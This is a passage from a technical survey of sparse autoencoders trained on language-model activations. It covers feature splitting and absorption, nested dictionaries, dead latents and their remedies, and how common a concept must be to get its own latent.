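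The firing rates in the table come from the L0 of the combined dictionaries. Inserting the 657 novel latents raised L0 from 35.2 to 53.1, so their rates sum to 17.9, or 2.7 percent each on average. The complete 1,536-latent SAE had an L0 of 39.5, only 4.3 above the starting value, so less firing by the rest of the dictionary offset the other 13.6. In both groups of SAEs where the comparison is possible, novel latents fired about as often on average as the others. This result does not support the idea that rare latents come from new concepts and common ones from splitting, although averages can hide differences among the rarest latents.

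The boundary between novel and split latents is less clear than the labels suggest. Suppose that a narrow latent supplies a shared component of length 1, and that a more specific latent has the same component plus a perpendicular one of length r. The similarity between the two directions is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

Before the specific latent is inserted, the squared error is r², because the latent's own component is missing. Afterward the error is 1, because the shared component appears twice. Insertion therefore reduces the error when r is greater than 1, or equivalently when the similarity is below 0.71. A latent can pass both tests for novelty and still be a specialized version of an existing one, as long as it adds more than it duplicates. So the true share of splitting could be higher than estimated, especially between dictionaries of very different widths.

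Chance differences between training runs also make a few latents look novel. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width and found that 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6 percent would look novel even without added width. The best threshold depends on the model. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, 0.4 separated helpful from harmful insertions better than 0.7.

### Feature absorption

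The broad latent disappears in a clean split, but it can also survive and fail to fire on some of the cases it seems to cover because a more specific latent fires there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*, which studies how SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word.

One of these SAEs, with 16,000 latents, has a latent that fires on most words starting with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fires instead. Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to find the direction that represents "starts with S". The "short" latent's decoder column had a component in that direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Switching off the "short" latent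 strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the L1 penalty in a simple case. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S". A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

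$$\text{encoder rows: } f_1 - \delta f_2,\;\; f_2 \qquad \text{decoder columns: } f_1,\;\; f_2 + \delta f_1$$

For any other word starting with S, the activation vector is f₁, and only the broad latent fires. For "short", the vector is f₁ + f₂. The broad latent fires at strength 1 − δ and the specific one at strength 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ:

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

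The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where p₁₁ is the fraction of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the fraction with only the broad one. It is lowest at δ = 1, when the broad latent no longer fires on "short" at all. This version lets the second decoder column grow longer. If all columns must have length 1, the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive remains.

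The broad latent's firing rate stays at p₁₀ + p₁₁ while absorption is partial (δ < 1), because even a faint activation counts as firing, and drops to p₁₀ when absorption is complete (δ = 1). Chanin and colleagues found complete absorption in an SAE with four latents, trained on artificial data with four features. One feature was present 25 percent of the time, and another was present 5 percent of the time, always alongside the first. The broad latent fired only when the first feature appeared without the second, which implies a firing rate of 20 percent. When all the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one correctly.

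When the strength of the broad feature was varied, the broad latent fired faintly on some inputs that contained both features and not at all on others. Measuring only the firing rate therefore misses cases where absorption weakens the latent's activation without stopping it from firing.

Trained SAEs do not always reach the arrangement with the lowest loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial nested features. No run recovered all the features, and none produced the merged latents that theory predicts. Only a small fraction of the features had a matching latent, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. The proof explains why training favors absorption, but other errors can be more common.

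### Absorption in wider dictionaries

A wider dictionary has room for more latents like the one for "short", and each can fire in place of a broad latent on some words. To measure this, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the SAE's main latents for that letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent pointed slightly in the probe's direction and affected the model's answer far more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that meet these criteria.

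In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts the highest average rates at about 0.35.

These absorption rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where several latents together replace the broad one or where the broad latent still fires weakly. They also do not translate directly into firing rates, because the test counts common and rare words equally, while a broad latent loses far more firings when a common word gets its own latent. If common words tend to get latents first, an absorption rate of 0.35 could remove well over 35 percent of the broad latent's firings.

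A low L0 can distort latents even when no feature is a special case of another. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and the latents for the most frequent features were distorted most. Training favored the distorted SAE because its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. A similar problem could arise as a dictionary grows at a fixed L0, because the SAE gains latents for more of the concepts present on each token but can't use more latents at once.

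### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to reduce absorption. They train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. If the nested widths are m₁ < m₂ < … < m_J, the loss is a weighted sum with one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_j\, S(z_{1:m_j}) \right)$$

Here x̂_{1:m_j} is the reconstruction from the first m_j latents alone, S is a sparsity penalty, and w_j and λ_j are constants. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S", and only a larger one has a latent for "short". The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the specific latent, so its error would rise if the broad latent did not fire on that word.

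*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on artificial data in which each feature can appear only if its parent does. An ordinary SAE with the right number of latents showed absorption, in that parent latents did not fire when a child was active. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered the true features. *HiPACE* (2026) reports that, among SAEs trained on language models, Matryoshka designs performed best at moderate L0 on SAEBench, a set of standard tests that includes one for absorption.

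Nesting should therefore keep the firing rates of broad latents high as more specific ones are added. A broad latent that fires at a rate of 1 in 1,000, together with ten special cases that each fire at 1 in 10,000, would contribute 0.002 to L0, compared with 0.001 after a clean split or full absorption. At a fixed L0, other latents must then fire less, which may be one reason these SAEs reconstruct less well. *SynthSAEBench* compared five SAE designs on artificial data and found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. Their performance dropped at low L0, apparently because of dead latents.

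*Tree SAE* (2026) introduces a hierarchical design that had less splitting and absorption than Matryoshka SAEs at 6,000 latents but performed about the same at 49,000. L0 grew in proportion to width in this comparison, so width alone may not explain the change.

The Gemma 3 SAEs use a nested (Matryoshka) loss, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains, but the ordinary Gemma 2 SAEs do not. A difference between their firing-rate histograms could therefore come from the training method, the language model, or both.

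### Rare latents for common concepts

A latent can fire rarely because its concept is rare or because it covers only a small part of a common concept. For example, "the" is among the most common words in English, but a latent for "the" in machine-learning text fires only on the small share of occurrences in such text. Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern for "P" when it is a separate token at the start of a word. A narrow dictionary had one latent that seemed to fire on every such token, while a wider one had many, each for a different context.

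Bussmann and Leask described the same effect for days of the week in a comment below their post. One weekday latent in their 768-latent SAE had split into latents for individual days by a width of 49,152, alongside some that covered several days. Similarly, when a feature takes a continuous range of values (a feature manifold), many latents can each cover a small part of it.

After a latent splits, there may be no latent left whose firing rate reflects the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, dictionary learning splits hierarchies even when the model encodes them, so this split is not evidence that the language model lacks a single concept of punctuation.

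Counting the tokens on which at least one of a concept's latents fires would give a better estimate of how common the concept is. For ten latents that never fire together, this recovers the original rate of 1 in 1,000. However, it is difficult to decide which latents belong to the concept. Looking for similar decoder directions helps with ordinary splits but can miss absorption. For example, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction.

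## Why wider dictionaries have more dead latents

Many of the latents added to a very wide dictionary never fire. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the dead share rose from 2 percent at 1 million latents to 35 percent at 4 million and 65 percent at 34 million. The first increase in width therefore added 1.7 million live latents and 1.4 million dead ones, and the second added 9 million live latents and 20 million dead ones.

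Some of these latents may fire too rarely to appear in a 10-million-token sample, but this probably explains only a minority of them. The rest seem to result from training, which barely updates a latent that seldom fires.

### How a latent dies

After each batch of tokens, training moves every weight a small step in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the effect on latent i depends on the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ and the latent's decoder column d_i. On a token where the latent fires,

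$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\, e \cdot d_i$$

If this derivative is negative, a stronger activation would lower the loss, so training strengthens it. This happens when the decoder column points toward something the reconstruction is missing, with e · d_i above λ/2. Otherwise, training weakens the activation. On a token where the latent does not fire, a small change to its weights does not change the loss, so the token contributes no gradient to those weights.

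A new latent usually starts out pointing in a random direction, so many of its early firings lead to updates that weaken it. If it fires often, it has more chances to turn toward a useful direction before it stops firing. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent with a firing rate of 1 in 1,000 gets a gradient from about four tokens, while a latent with a rate of 1 in 1 million gets a gradient from one token about every 240 batches. Once a latent stops firing, it gets no gradient and can recover only if changes to other weights make it fire again. At a fixed L0, each added latent lowers the mean firing rate, so more of the dictionary is at risk of dying.

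TopK has no L1 penalty, but a latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the k largest in the dictionary. With k = 32, a dictionary of 16,384 has 512 latents for each one that can fire on a given token, and a dictionary of 1,048,576 has 32,768. A latent can match many tokens fairly well and still be dead because at least 32 others always match better.

The optimizer can also increase the number of dead latents. Most SAEs use Adam, which sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how these averages go stale while a latent is inactive. When the latent finally fires, they can produce an oversized step that makes it inactive again. Simon, Adams and Zou also found that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents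 that were active at the start. In one series of ReLU SAEs, raising the L1 coefficient to 0.1 left about 80 percent of latents dead.

The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* attributed the cluster of nearly dead latents in the 2023 histograms to the L1 penalty, which had suppressed them before they developed useful decoder directions. The encoder rows of these latents all point the same way because their remaining weight is mainly on neurons that are weakly active on all text, where it acts as an extra negative bias.

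### Counts at different widths

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) counts dead latents in Llama 3.1 8B SAEs of three widths, each trained on 800 million tokens. Some of these SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. Others reconstruct the attention output, which is what a layer adds to that vector after gathering information from earlier tokens. The table shows the share of dead latents.

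| Activations | L0 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, attention output | 32 | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 64 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 128 | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 32 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 64 | 2% | 8% | 19% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
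| Layer 23, residual stream | 32 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 64 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The dead share usually rises with width, by an amount that depends on the layer and L0. In the layer 23 residual stream, it stays close to zero at all three widths. The number of live latents keeps growing even where the dead share is high. In the layer 15 residual stream with an L0 of 32, it grows from about 12,000 to 25,000 as the width quadruples.

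Dictionaries with the same mean firing rate can have different shares of dead latents. In the layer 15 residual stream, an L0 of 32 with 16,384 latents, 64 with 32,768 and 128 with 65,536 all give a mean rate of 1 in 512, but the dead shares are 27, 8 and 0.4 percent. Raising L0 in proportion to the width more than offset the effect of the added latents in this and every other set of activations that Wang and colleagues tested.

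The exact percentages are less reliable than the trends. Wang and colleagues found that 37 percent of latents were dead in another set of runs on the layer 15 attention output, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 60. The table gives 55 percent for almost the same settings.

*ELROND* (2026) covers a wider range of widths on a different kind of data, 50,000 gradients from an image-generating diffusion model. With k = 32, the share of latents that fired at least once fell from 73 percent at 2,048 latents to 14 percent at 65,536. The number of live latents rose from 1,497 to 9,228, a factor of about 1.4 for each doubling of the width. The 1.6 million firings were enough for every latent in the widest dictionary to fire 24 times, so a shortage of firings does not explain why so many were dead.

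Very narrow dictionaries can have almost no dead latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average of at most one dead latent for each of five SAE designs with 3,072 latents and an L0 of about 32, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. But live latents are not always useful. In a design that picks latents one at a time, 874 of the 3,072 were duplicates.

The training method can matter as much as the width. In tests on GPT-2 Small with about 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent were dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7 percent of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported under 1 percent dead with an improved recipe, based on SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on small models. Anthropic said it had also increased the width to several million "without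 issues". Templeton and colleagues used this recipe for Claude 3 Sonnet, where 35 percent of 4 million latents were dead. They had changed the language model as well as the width, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from width.

### Whether dead latents are only rare

If a latent fires independently on each token with probability p, the chance that it stays silent over T tokens is

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

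In practice, firings tend to cluster. A latent for one particular lighthouse might fire ten times in an article and then not again for millions of tokens. If firings come in independent bursts of b tokens, the sample contains only about pT/b bursts, and the chance that the latent never fires rises to about e^(−pT/b). The table gives the results of both formulas for a sample of 10 million tokens.

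| Firing rate | Expected firings | Chance of silence, independent firings | Chance of silence, bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

The usual test can therefore label a working latent as dead if its rate is around 10⁻⁷, or even 10⁻⁶ if its firings come in bursts. How many latents are mislabeled this way depends on how many have rates that low.

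The Claude 3 Sonnet counts allow a rough check. Suppose every latent works, firing rates are log-normal, firings are independent and L0 is 300, its upper limit. A spread of just over one decade would then match the 2 percent of latents that appeared dead in the narrowest SAE. With the same spread, about 6 percent would appear dead at 4 million latents and 23 percent at 34 million, but the actual figures were 35 and 65 percent. If latents instead fire in bursts of ten tokens, refitting the spread raises the prediction for the widest SAE only to about a third.

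Rare firing could explain all three counts if the spread in firing rates grew with width, to about 1.5 decades at 4 million latents and 1.6 at 34 million. The counts alone cannot rule this out. But in the Llama results, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires about 4,900 times in 10 million tokens, yet 61 percent of the latents for the layer 15 residual stream were dead. A log-normal distribution would need an even larger spread, about two decades, to leave that many dead. The averages that O'Neill and colleagues reported for computer science abstracts imply a spread of at most about 0.8 decades, although those SAEs worked on a different kind of data.

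Longer tests also suggest that many dead latents never fire, rather than firing rarely. Simon and colleagues found that the dead share leveled off after about 100,000 test examples, in language models as well as models of images and proteins. If the remaining dead latents were just rare, larger samples would have kept finding ones that fire. Their dictionaries had 8,192 latents, so the result may not hold at widths of many millions, where more latents could have firing rates near 10⁻⁷.

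Artificial data can show whether a latent fires rarely because its feature is rare. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features, each with a base firing probability of at least 1 in 2,000. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Matryoshka SAEs still had dead latents at low L0, which cannot be explained by a shortage of features common enough to detect.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

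The share of latents that are dead can differ widely between models, even with the same SAE settings. Using identical settings, including the auxiliary loss described below, Simon and colleagues found that almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structure. In the protein model ESM3, the dead share ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the layer. The cause was a constant offset in the activations.

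Let μ be the average activation vector and w_i the encoder row of latent i. Before training, with the learned offsets at zero, the match between the latent and an input x has two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The term w_i · μ is the same for every input, and if μ is large, it can outweigh the terms that vary. A latent then never fires if its row points away from μ, and fires on every input if its row points toward μ.

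Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows, they derived the expected dead shares at the start of training:

$$P(\text{dead, ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{dead, TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \quad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

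Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is the largest fluctuation expected among the test examples, about 4.26 for a test of 100,000. t_k measures how high a latent must rank to get one of the k places.

The TopK formula depends on width because t_k grows with N. For k = 64 and γ = 3, where the approximation begins to work well, the predicted dead share is 84 percent with 8,192 latents, 97 percent with 131,072 and over 99 percent with 1 million. The number of live latents rises only from about 1,300 to 8,100 while the width grows 128-fold. With ReLU alone, about 8 percent would be dead at every width.

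The offset correlated closely with the share of latents that were initially dead across 454 combinations of model and layer (rank correlation 0.89 for TopK). Real activations often have more extreme fluctuations than the normal distribution predicts, so some latents fire that the ReLU formula would count as dead.

Training can revive some of these dead latents. Latents that were outranked for the k places often recover once training makes the top-ranked latents fire less strongly. Latents whose match is always negative can't recover until the learned offset b_pre approaches μ, which takes much longer. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

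Mean-centering sets b_pre to a typical activation vector before training. It cut the share of latents that started out dead from 83 percent to near zero on ESM3, and from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold 3. A centered ESM3 dictionary with 2,048 latents also captured more known biological concepts than an uncentered one with 8,192 (100 of 187, compared with 73).

A constant offset in the activations cannot explain every wide dictionary with many dead latents. Gao and colleagues centered their activations, so the 90 percent of latents that died without countermeasures probably had another cause. Anthropic's 2024 recipe starts both SAE biases at zero, so a constant offset in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations could have contributed to the dead latents in the SAEs trained on that model. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tested, but only with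 dictionaries of 8,192 latents.

Latents can also start out pointing in directions where the activations barely vary. Wang and colleagues estimated that attention outputs effectively use about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for the residual stream. Across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs had more dead latents where this percentage was lower. Wang and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation whose mechanism is unresolved. Simon and colleagues found an extreme case in the genomic model Evo 1, where four of 4,096 directions held 99 percent of the variance. Centering left 73 percent of latents dead at the start, because nearly all the latents that activated were aligned with those four directions.

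### Tied initialization, auxiliary losses and resampling

Tied initialization starts each latent's encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, though training can later move them apart. The latent therefore initially fires on vectors that its decoder column can help to rebuild. Without tied initialization, a latent might detect one direction and add an unrelated one to the reconstruction, which would usually increase the error and weaken the latent.

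The extra training signal that Gao and colleagues gave to dead latents comes from an auxiliary loss called AuxK. On each token, it takes the dead latents with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the error left by the rest of the SAE. If ê is their reconstruction of the error e, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

where α is typically 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient toward whatever the dictionary is missing, and adds only about 10 percent to the computing cost.

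Gao and colleagues tested these measures on GPT-2 Small with about 2 million latents and k = 32. They credited most of the reduction in dead latents to combining AuxK with tied initialization. When they used either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. They also reported anecdotal evidence that lower learning rates help.

Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, periodically gives dead latents new weights aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It can work well. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their ReLU SAEs, which had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs. A related method called ghost grads passes a gradient through latents that are not firing. Anthropic reported in February 2024 that ghost grads greatly improved SAEs on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones.

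By April, Anthropic had dropped both methods because so few latents were dying. Its new recipe combined tied initialization with an L1 coefficient that rises from zero over the first 5 percent of training and a learning rate that falls to zero over the last 20 percent. Raising the L1 coefficient gradually gives latents time to learn a useful direction before the full penalty applies. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which of them kept the number of dead latents low.

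AuxK helps some dead latents more than others. It applies ReLU before reconstructing the error, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token gets no gradient from it. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, AuxK mainly kept borderline latents from dying and did little for those that were dead from the start because of a large offset. On ESM3, AuxK reduced the final share of dead latents from about 75 to 25 percent, while centering kept it near zero.

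Reviving many dead latents may also improve the reconstruction only a little. Wang and colleagues tested AuxK on the layer 15 attention output of Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50. AuxK cut the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 55, which nearly doubled the number of live latents but reduced the reconstruction error by only 3.4 percent. Their own method, which initializes all latents in directions where the activations vary, left four dead latents and reduced the error by 5.1 percent. The number of live latents was almost the same with both methods, so their quality also affected the error.

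That method still left many latents dead in a dictionary of 1 million. Wang and colleagues then added SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a latent's running averages only when the latent receives a gradient. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87 percent to under 1 percent.

These remedies complicate comparisons between firing-rate histograms. A latent that AuxK revives, but that then fires only once in several million tokens, appears at the far left of the histogram. Two dictionaries of equal width can therefore have different low-rate tails because the experimenters treated dead latents differently.

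### How many training tokens a wider dictionary needs

Over a training run of T tokens, the average latent fires L0 × T/N times. If T stays the same while N doubles, the average latent has half as many firings to learn from. The Llama and *ELROND* comparisons both used the same amount of data at every width, so some of the rise in their share of dead latents may come from having less training data per latent rather than from width itself.

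Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens SAEs needed before the loss stopped improving. This grew with the number of latents, N, as about N^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and N^0.65 for GPT-4. At a fixed k, the average number of firings per latent by that point therefore falls as about N^−0.4 and N^−0.35, or by 24 and 22 percent with each doubling of the width. If the GPT-4 trend held from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents, the average latent in the wider dictionary would have only 18 percent as many firings.

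Gao and colleagues point out that this trend "must break at some point", because the number of tokens that give each latent a gradient would otherwise approach zero. If an average latent needs at least m firings to learn its direction, then

$$T \ge \frac{mN}{k}$$

and the tokens required must eventually grow in proportion to N. The cost of training grows with N × T, so it would then quadruple with each doubling of the width. Under the measured trends, it roughly triples.

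Even a long training run may not be enough for the rarest latents. A latent with a firing rate of 10⁻⁷ would fire about 80 times in the 800 million tokens that Wang and colleagues used, and about 4,000 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE. Gao and colleagues ran out of compute before that SAE converged, so its 7 percent share of dead latents could have changed with more training.

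The average loss can also level off while many rare latents are still changing, because each one affects few tokens. The measured exponents describe when the reconstruction stops improving noticeably, which may be before the low-rate tail of the histogram settles.

### Splitting compute between width and training time

With a fixed budget, a wider dictionary means fewer training steps. Templeton and colleagues looked for the split that gave the lowest loss, and found that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with the budget than the best number of steps. If the best width grows as C^a, where C is the compute, then the number of steps grows as C^(1−a). At a fixed L0, the average number of firings per latent is then proportional to

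$$C^{\,1-2a}$$

which falls as the budget grows whenever a is above one half. For example, if a were 0.55, a 32-fold increase in width would come with only a 17-fold increase in training tokens, and each latent would fire about 47 percent fewer times during training. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that the trend might change at larger budgets.

Scaling Monosemanticity trained its 34-million-latent SAE for a number of steps chosen to minimize the loss within its compute budget, without waiting for every latent to learn. In that run, 65 percent of the latents were dead. The loss contains no penalty for dead latents, so the split of compute between dictionary width and training steps that minimizes it can leave a large part of the dictionary unused.

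Gao and colleagues consider this way of choosing a width "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs because researchers want the latents themselves, whereas users of a language model mostly want its predictions. A wider SAE can also reach a low error more easily, which makes comparisons across widths unfair. They would prefer a token budget between the one that reaches a given error with the least compute and the one needed for full convergence. The best learning rate for full convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed budget. They also noticed that lowering the rate at the end of a budget-limited run reduced the number of dead latents.

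Two SAEs with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in how often their latents fire during training. Anthropic described cases in which halving the width and doubling the training time changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1 percent but lowered L0 by 30 percent. The average latent in the narrower SAE would have fired 1.4 times as often per token and 2.8 times as often over the whole run.

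## How common a concept must be to get its own latent

A latent learns only from tokens on which it fires, so a concept that rarely appears in the training text may never get one. Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept had to be to get a latent in their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The rarest concepts that usually had a latent appeared roughly once every N tokens, where N is the number of live latents in the dictionary. That was about once per million tokens for the narrowest dictionary and once per 12 million for the widest.

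### The completeness study

For each concept, they followed three steps:

1. Give the language model a short prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents fire on the last token.
2. Take the five latents with the largest activations and have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
3. Have a person judge whether any of the explanations names the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

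The judging was strict. An explanation would just pass if it mentioned mid-20th century physicists, "especially" Feynman, but would fail if it said "such as" Feynman instead.

The concepts came from four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 in each. Templeton and colleagues chose single-word names that have few other meanings and vary widely in frequency. To measure frequency, they searched text similar to the SAEs' training data for each name with a space on either side.

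Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a dedicated latent, and elements mentioned rarely or not at all did not. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The threshold frequency, at which a concept has a 50 percent chance of having a dedicated latent, was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, it was slightly below 1/N_alive. The table gives 1/N_alive for each dictionary and the number of times a name of that frequency would appear in 10 million tokens.

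| Width | Live latents | 1/N_alive | Mentions in 10 million tokens | Upper limit on the mean firing rate of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4,194,304 | 2.73 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.85 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly overlapped. In symbols, if f is the frequency of a concept's name, then

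$$P(\text{dedicated latent}) \approx g(f \times N_{\text{alive}})$$

where g is the same function for all three dictionaries. Plotted against the logarithm of f × N_alive, it is S-shaped, and it reaches one half when the product is slightly below 1. For a name that appears once in 3 million tokens, the product is 0.34 in the narrowest dictionary, 0.91 in the middle one and 3.9 in the widest. The concept would therefore probably lack a latent in the first, have roughly an even chance in the second and probably have one in the third.

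The overlap is evidence that the number of live latents matters more than the total width. From the narrowest dictionary to the widest, the width grows 32-fold but the number of live latents only 11-fold. If the threshold had scaled with the total width, this rescaling would have left the curves almost a factor of three apart.

### Name counts and firing rates

In every row of the table, the upper limit on the mean firing rate is 300 times 1/N_alive, because it assumes an L0 of 300. This limit isn't directly comparable with the threshold, which is based on mentions of a name, whereas a firing rate includes every token on which a latent is active. Comparing them directly makes a concept at the threshold seem far too rare to have an ordinary latent.

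A latent can fire on many more tokens than those containing the name. Templeton and colleagues found that many country latents also fire on descriptions of the country. Suppose an article about Iceland contains five mentions that the search would find, and the Iceland latent fires on 200 of the article's tokens. If all text about Iceland were similar, the latent's firing rate would be 40 times the frequency of the name.

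The typical firing rate is also lower than the mean, by a factor of 14 if rates follow a log-normal distribution with a spread of one decade. Combined with the factor of 40 from the Iceland example, this would more than account for a 300-fold gap. Both factors are only illustrative, because Templeton and colleagues did not publish firing rates for the latents they matched to concepts.

In the widest dictionary, the name of a concept at the threshold appears, on average, less than once in the 10 million tokens used to test for dead latents. If the concept's latent fired only on its name, and mentions of the name occurred independently of each other, the latent would have at least a 43 percent chance of being counted as dead.

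### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in the 34-million-latent dictionary, they found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They concluded that the model probably contains many more features than they had found, and that larger SAEs might recover some of them.

A reconstruction can keep a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would be enough to specify New York City. Relatively few latents can cover many concepts this way. A thousand broad latents form almost 500,000 pairs, although most pairs would not describe anything real.

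The threshold therefore shows when a single latent becomes specific to a concept, not when the concept first affects the reconstruction. The latent need not cover the whole concept, because the judges also accepted latents for part of it. If "San Francisco" had split into latents for different aspects of the city, any one of them could have passed.

### How reliable the counts are

Searching for a name with spaces around it can overcount or undercount mentions. Templeton and colleagues note that "lead" produces false matches because it is also a common verb. The search also misses names followed by a comma or a period. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of how models recall facts, therefore counts both all mentions of an entity and mentions in one particular form. A latent for iron that also fires on "Fe" would learn from both forms, but a search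 for "iron" would miss "Fe".

String searches can greatly miscount how often an entity appears in training text. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, compared them with a method that identifies which entity a passage refers to. Some string searches found fewer than 10 documents for very common entities and none for moderately common ones. Searching for alternative names found more text, but much of it was probably irrelevant because the names were ambiguous.

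If the search missed the same share of mentions for every concept, the measured threshold would be off by the same factor in all three dictionaries, and the curves would still overlap after rescaling. For example, if the search found half of all mentions, the true threshold would be slightly below 2/N_alive. How the threshold changes with width is therefore more certain than how close it is to 1/N_alive, which depends partly on how Templeton and colleagues counted mentions.

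The search for latents counted only the five strongest, although up to 300 were active on an average token. It would have missed a dedicated latent that ranked sixth or fired earlier in the prompt. The concepts were also easy to name. Templeton and colleagues found latents for abstract ideas such as sarcasm and errors in code, but a string search cannot measure how common those ideas are, so it is unknown whether they follow the same rule.

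Whether a concept gets its own latent also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes nine SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Some latents in each SAE had no match in any of the others, and the fitted trend implied that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were added. A concept near the threshold might therefore gain or lose its latent if the same dictionary were retrained from different starting weights. Averaging over hundreds of concepts makes the threshold less sensitive to this variation.

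### Concepts that appear once in a billion tokens

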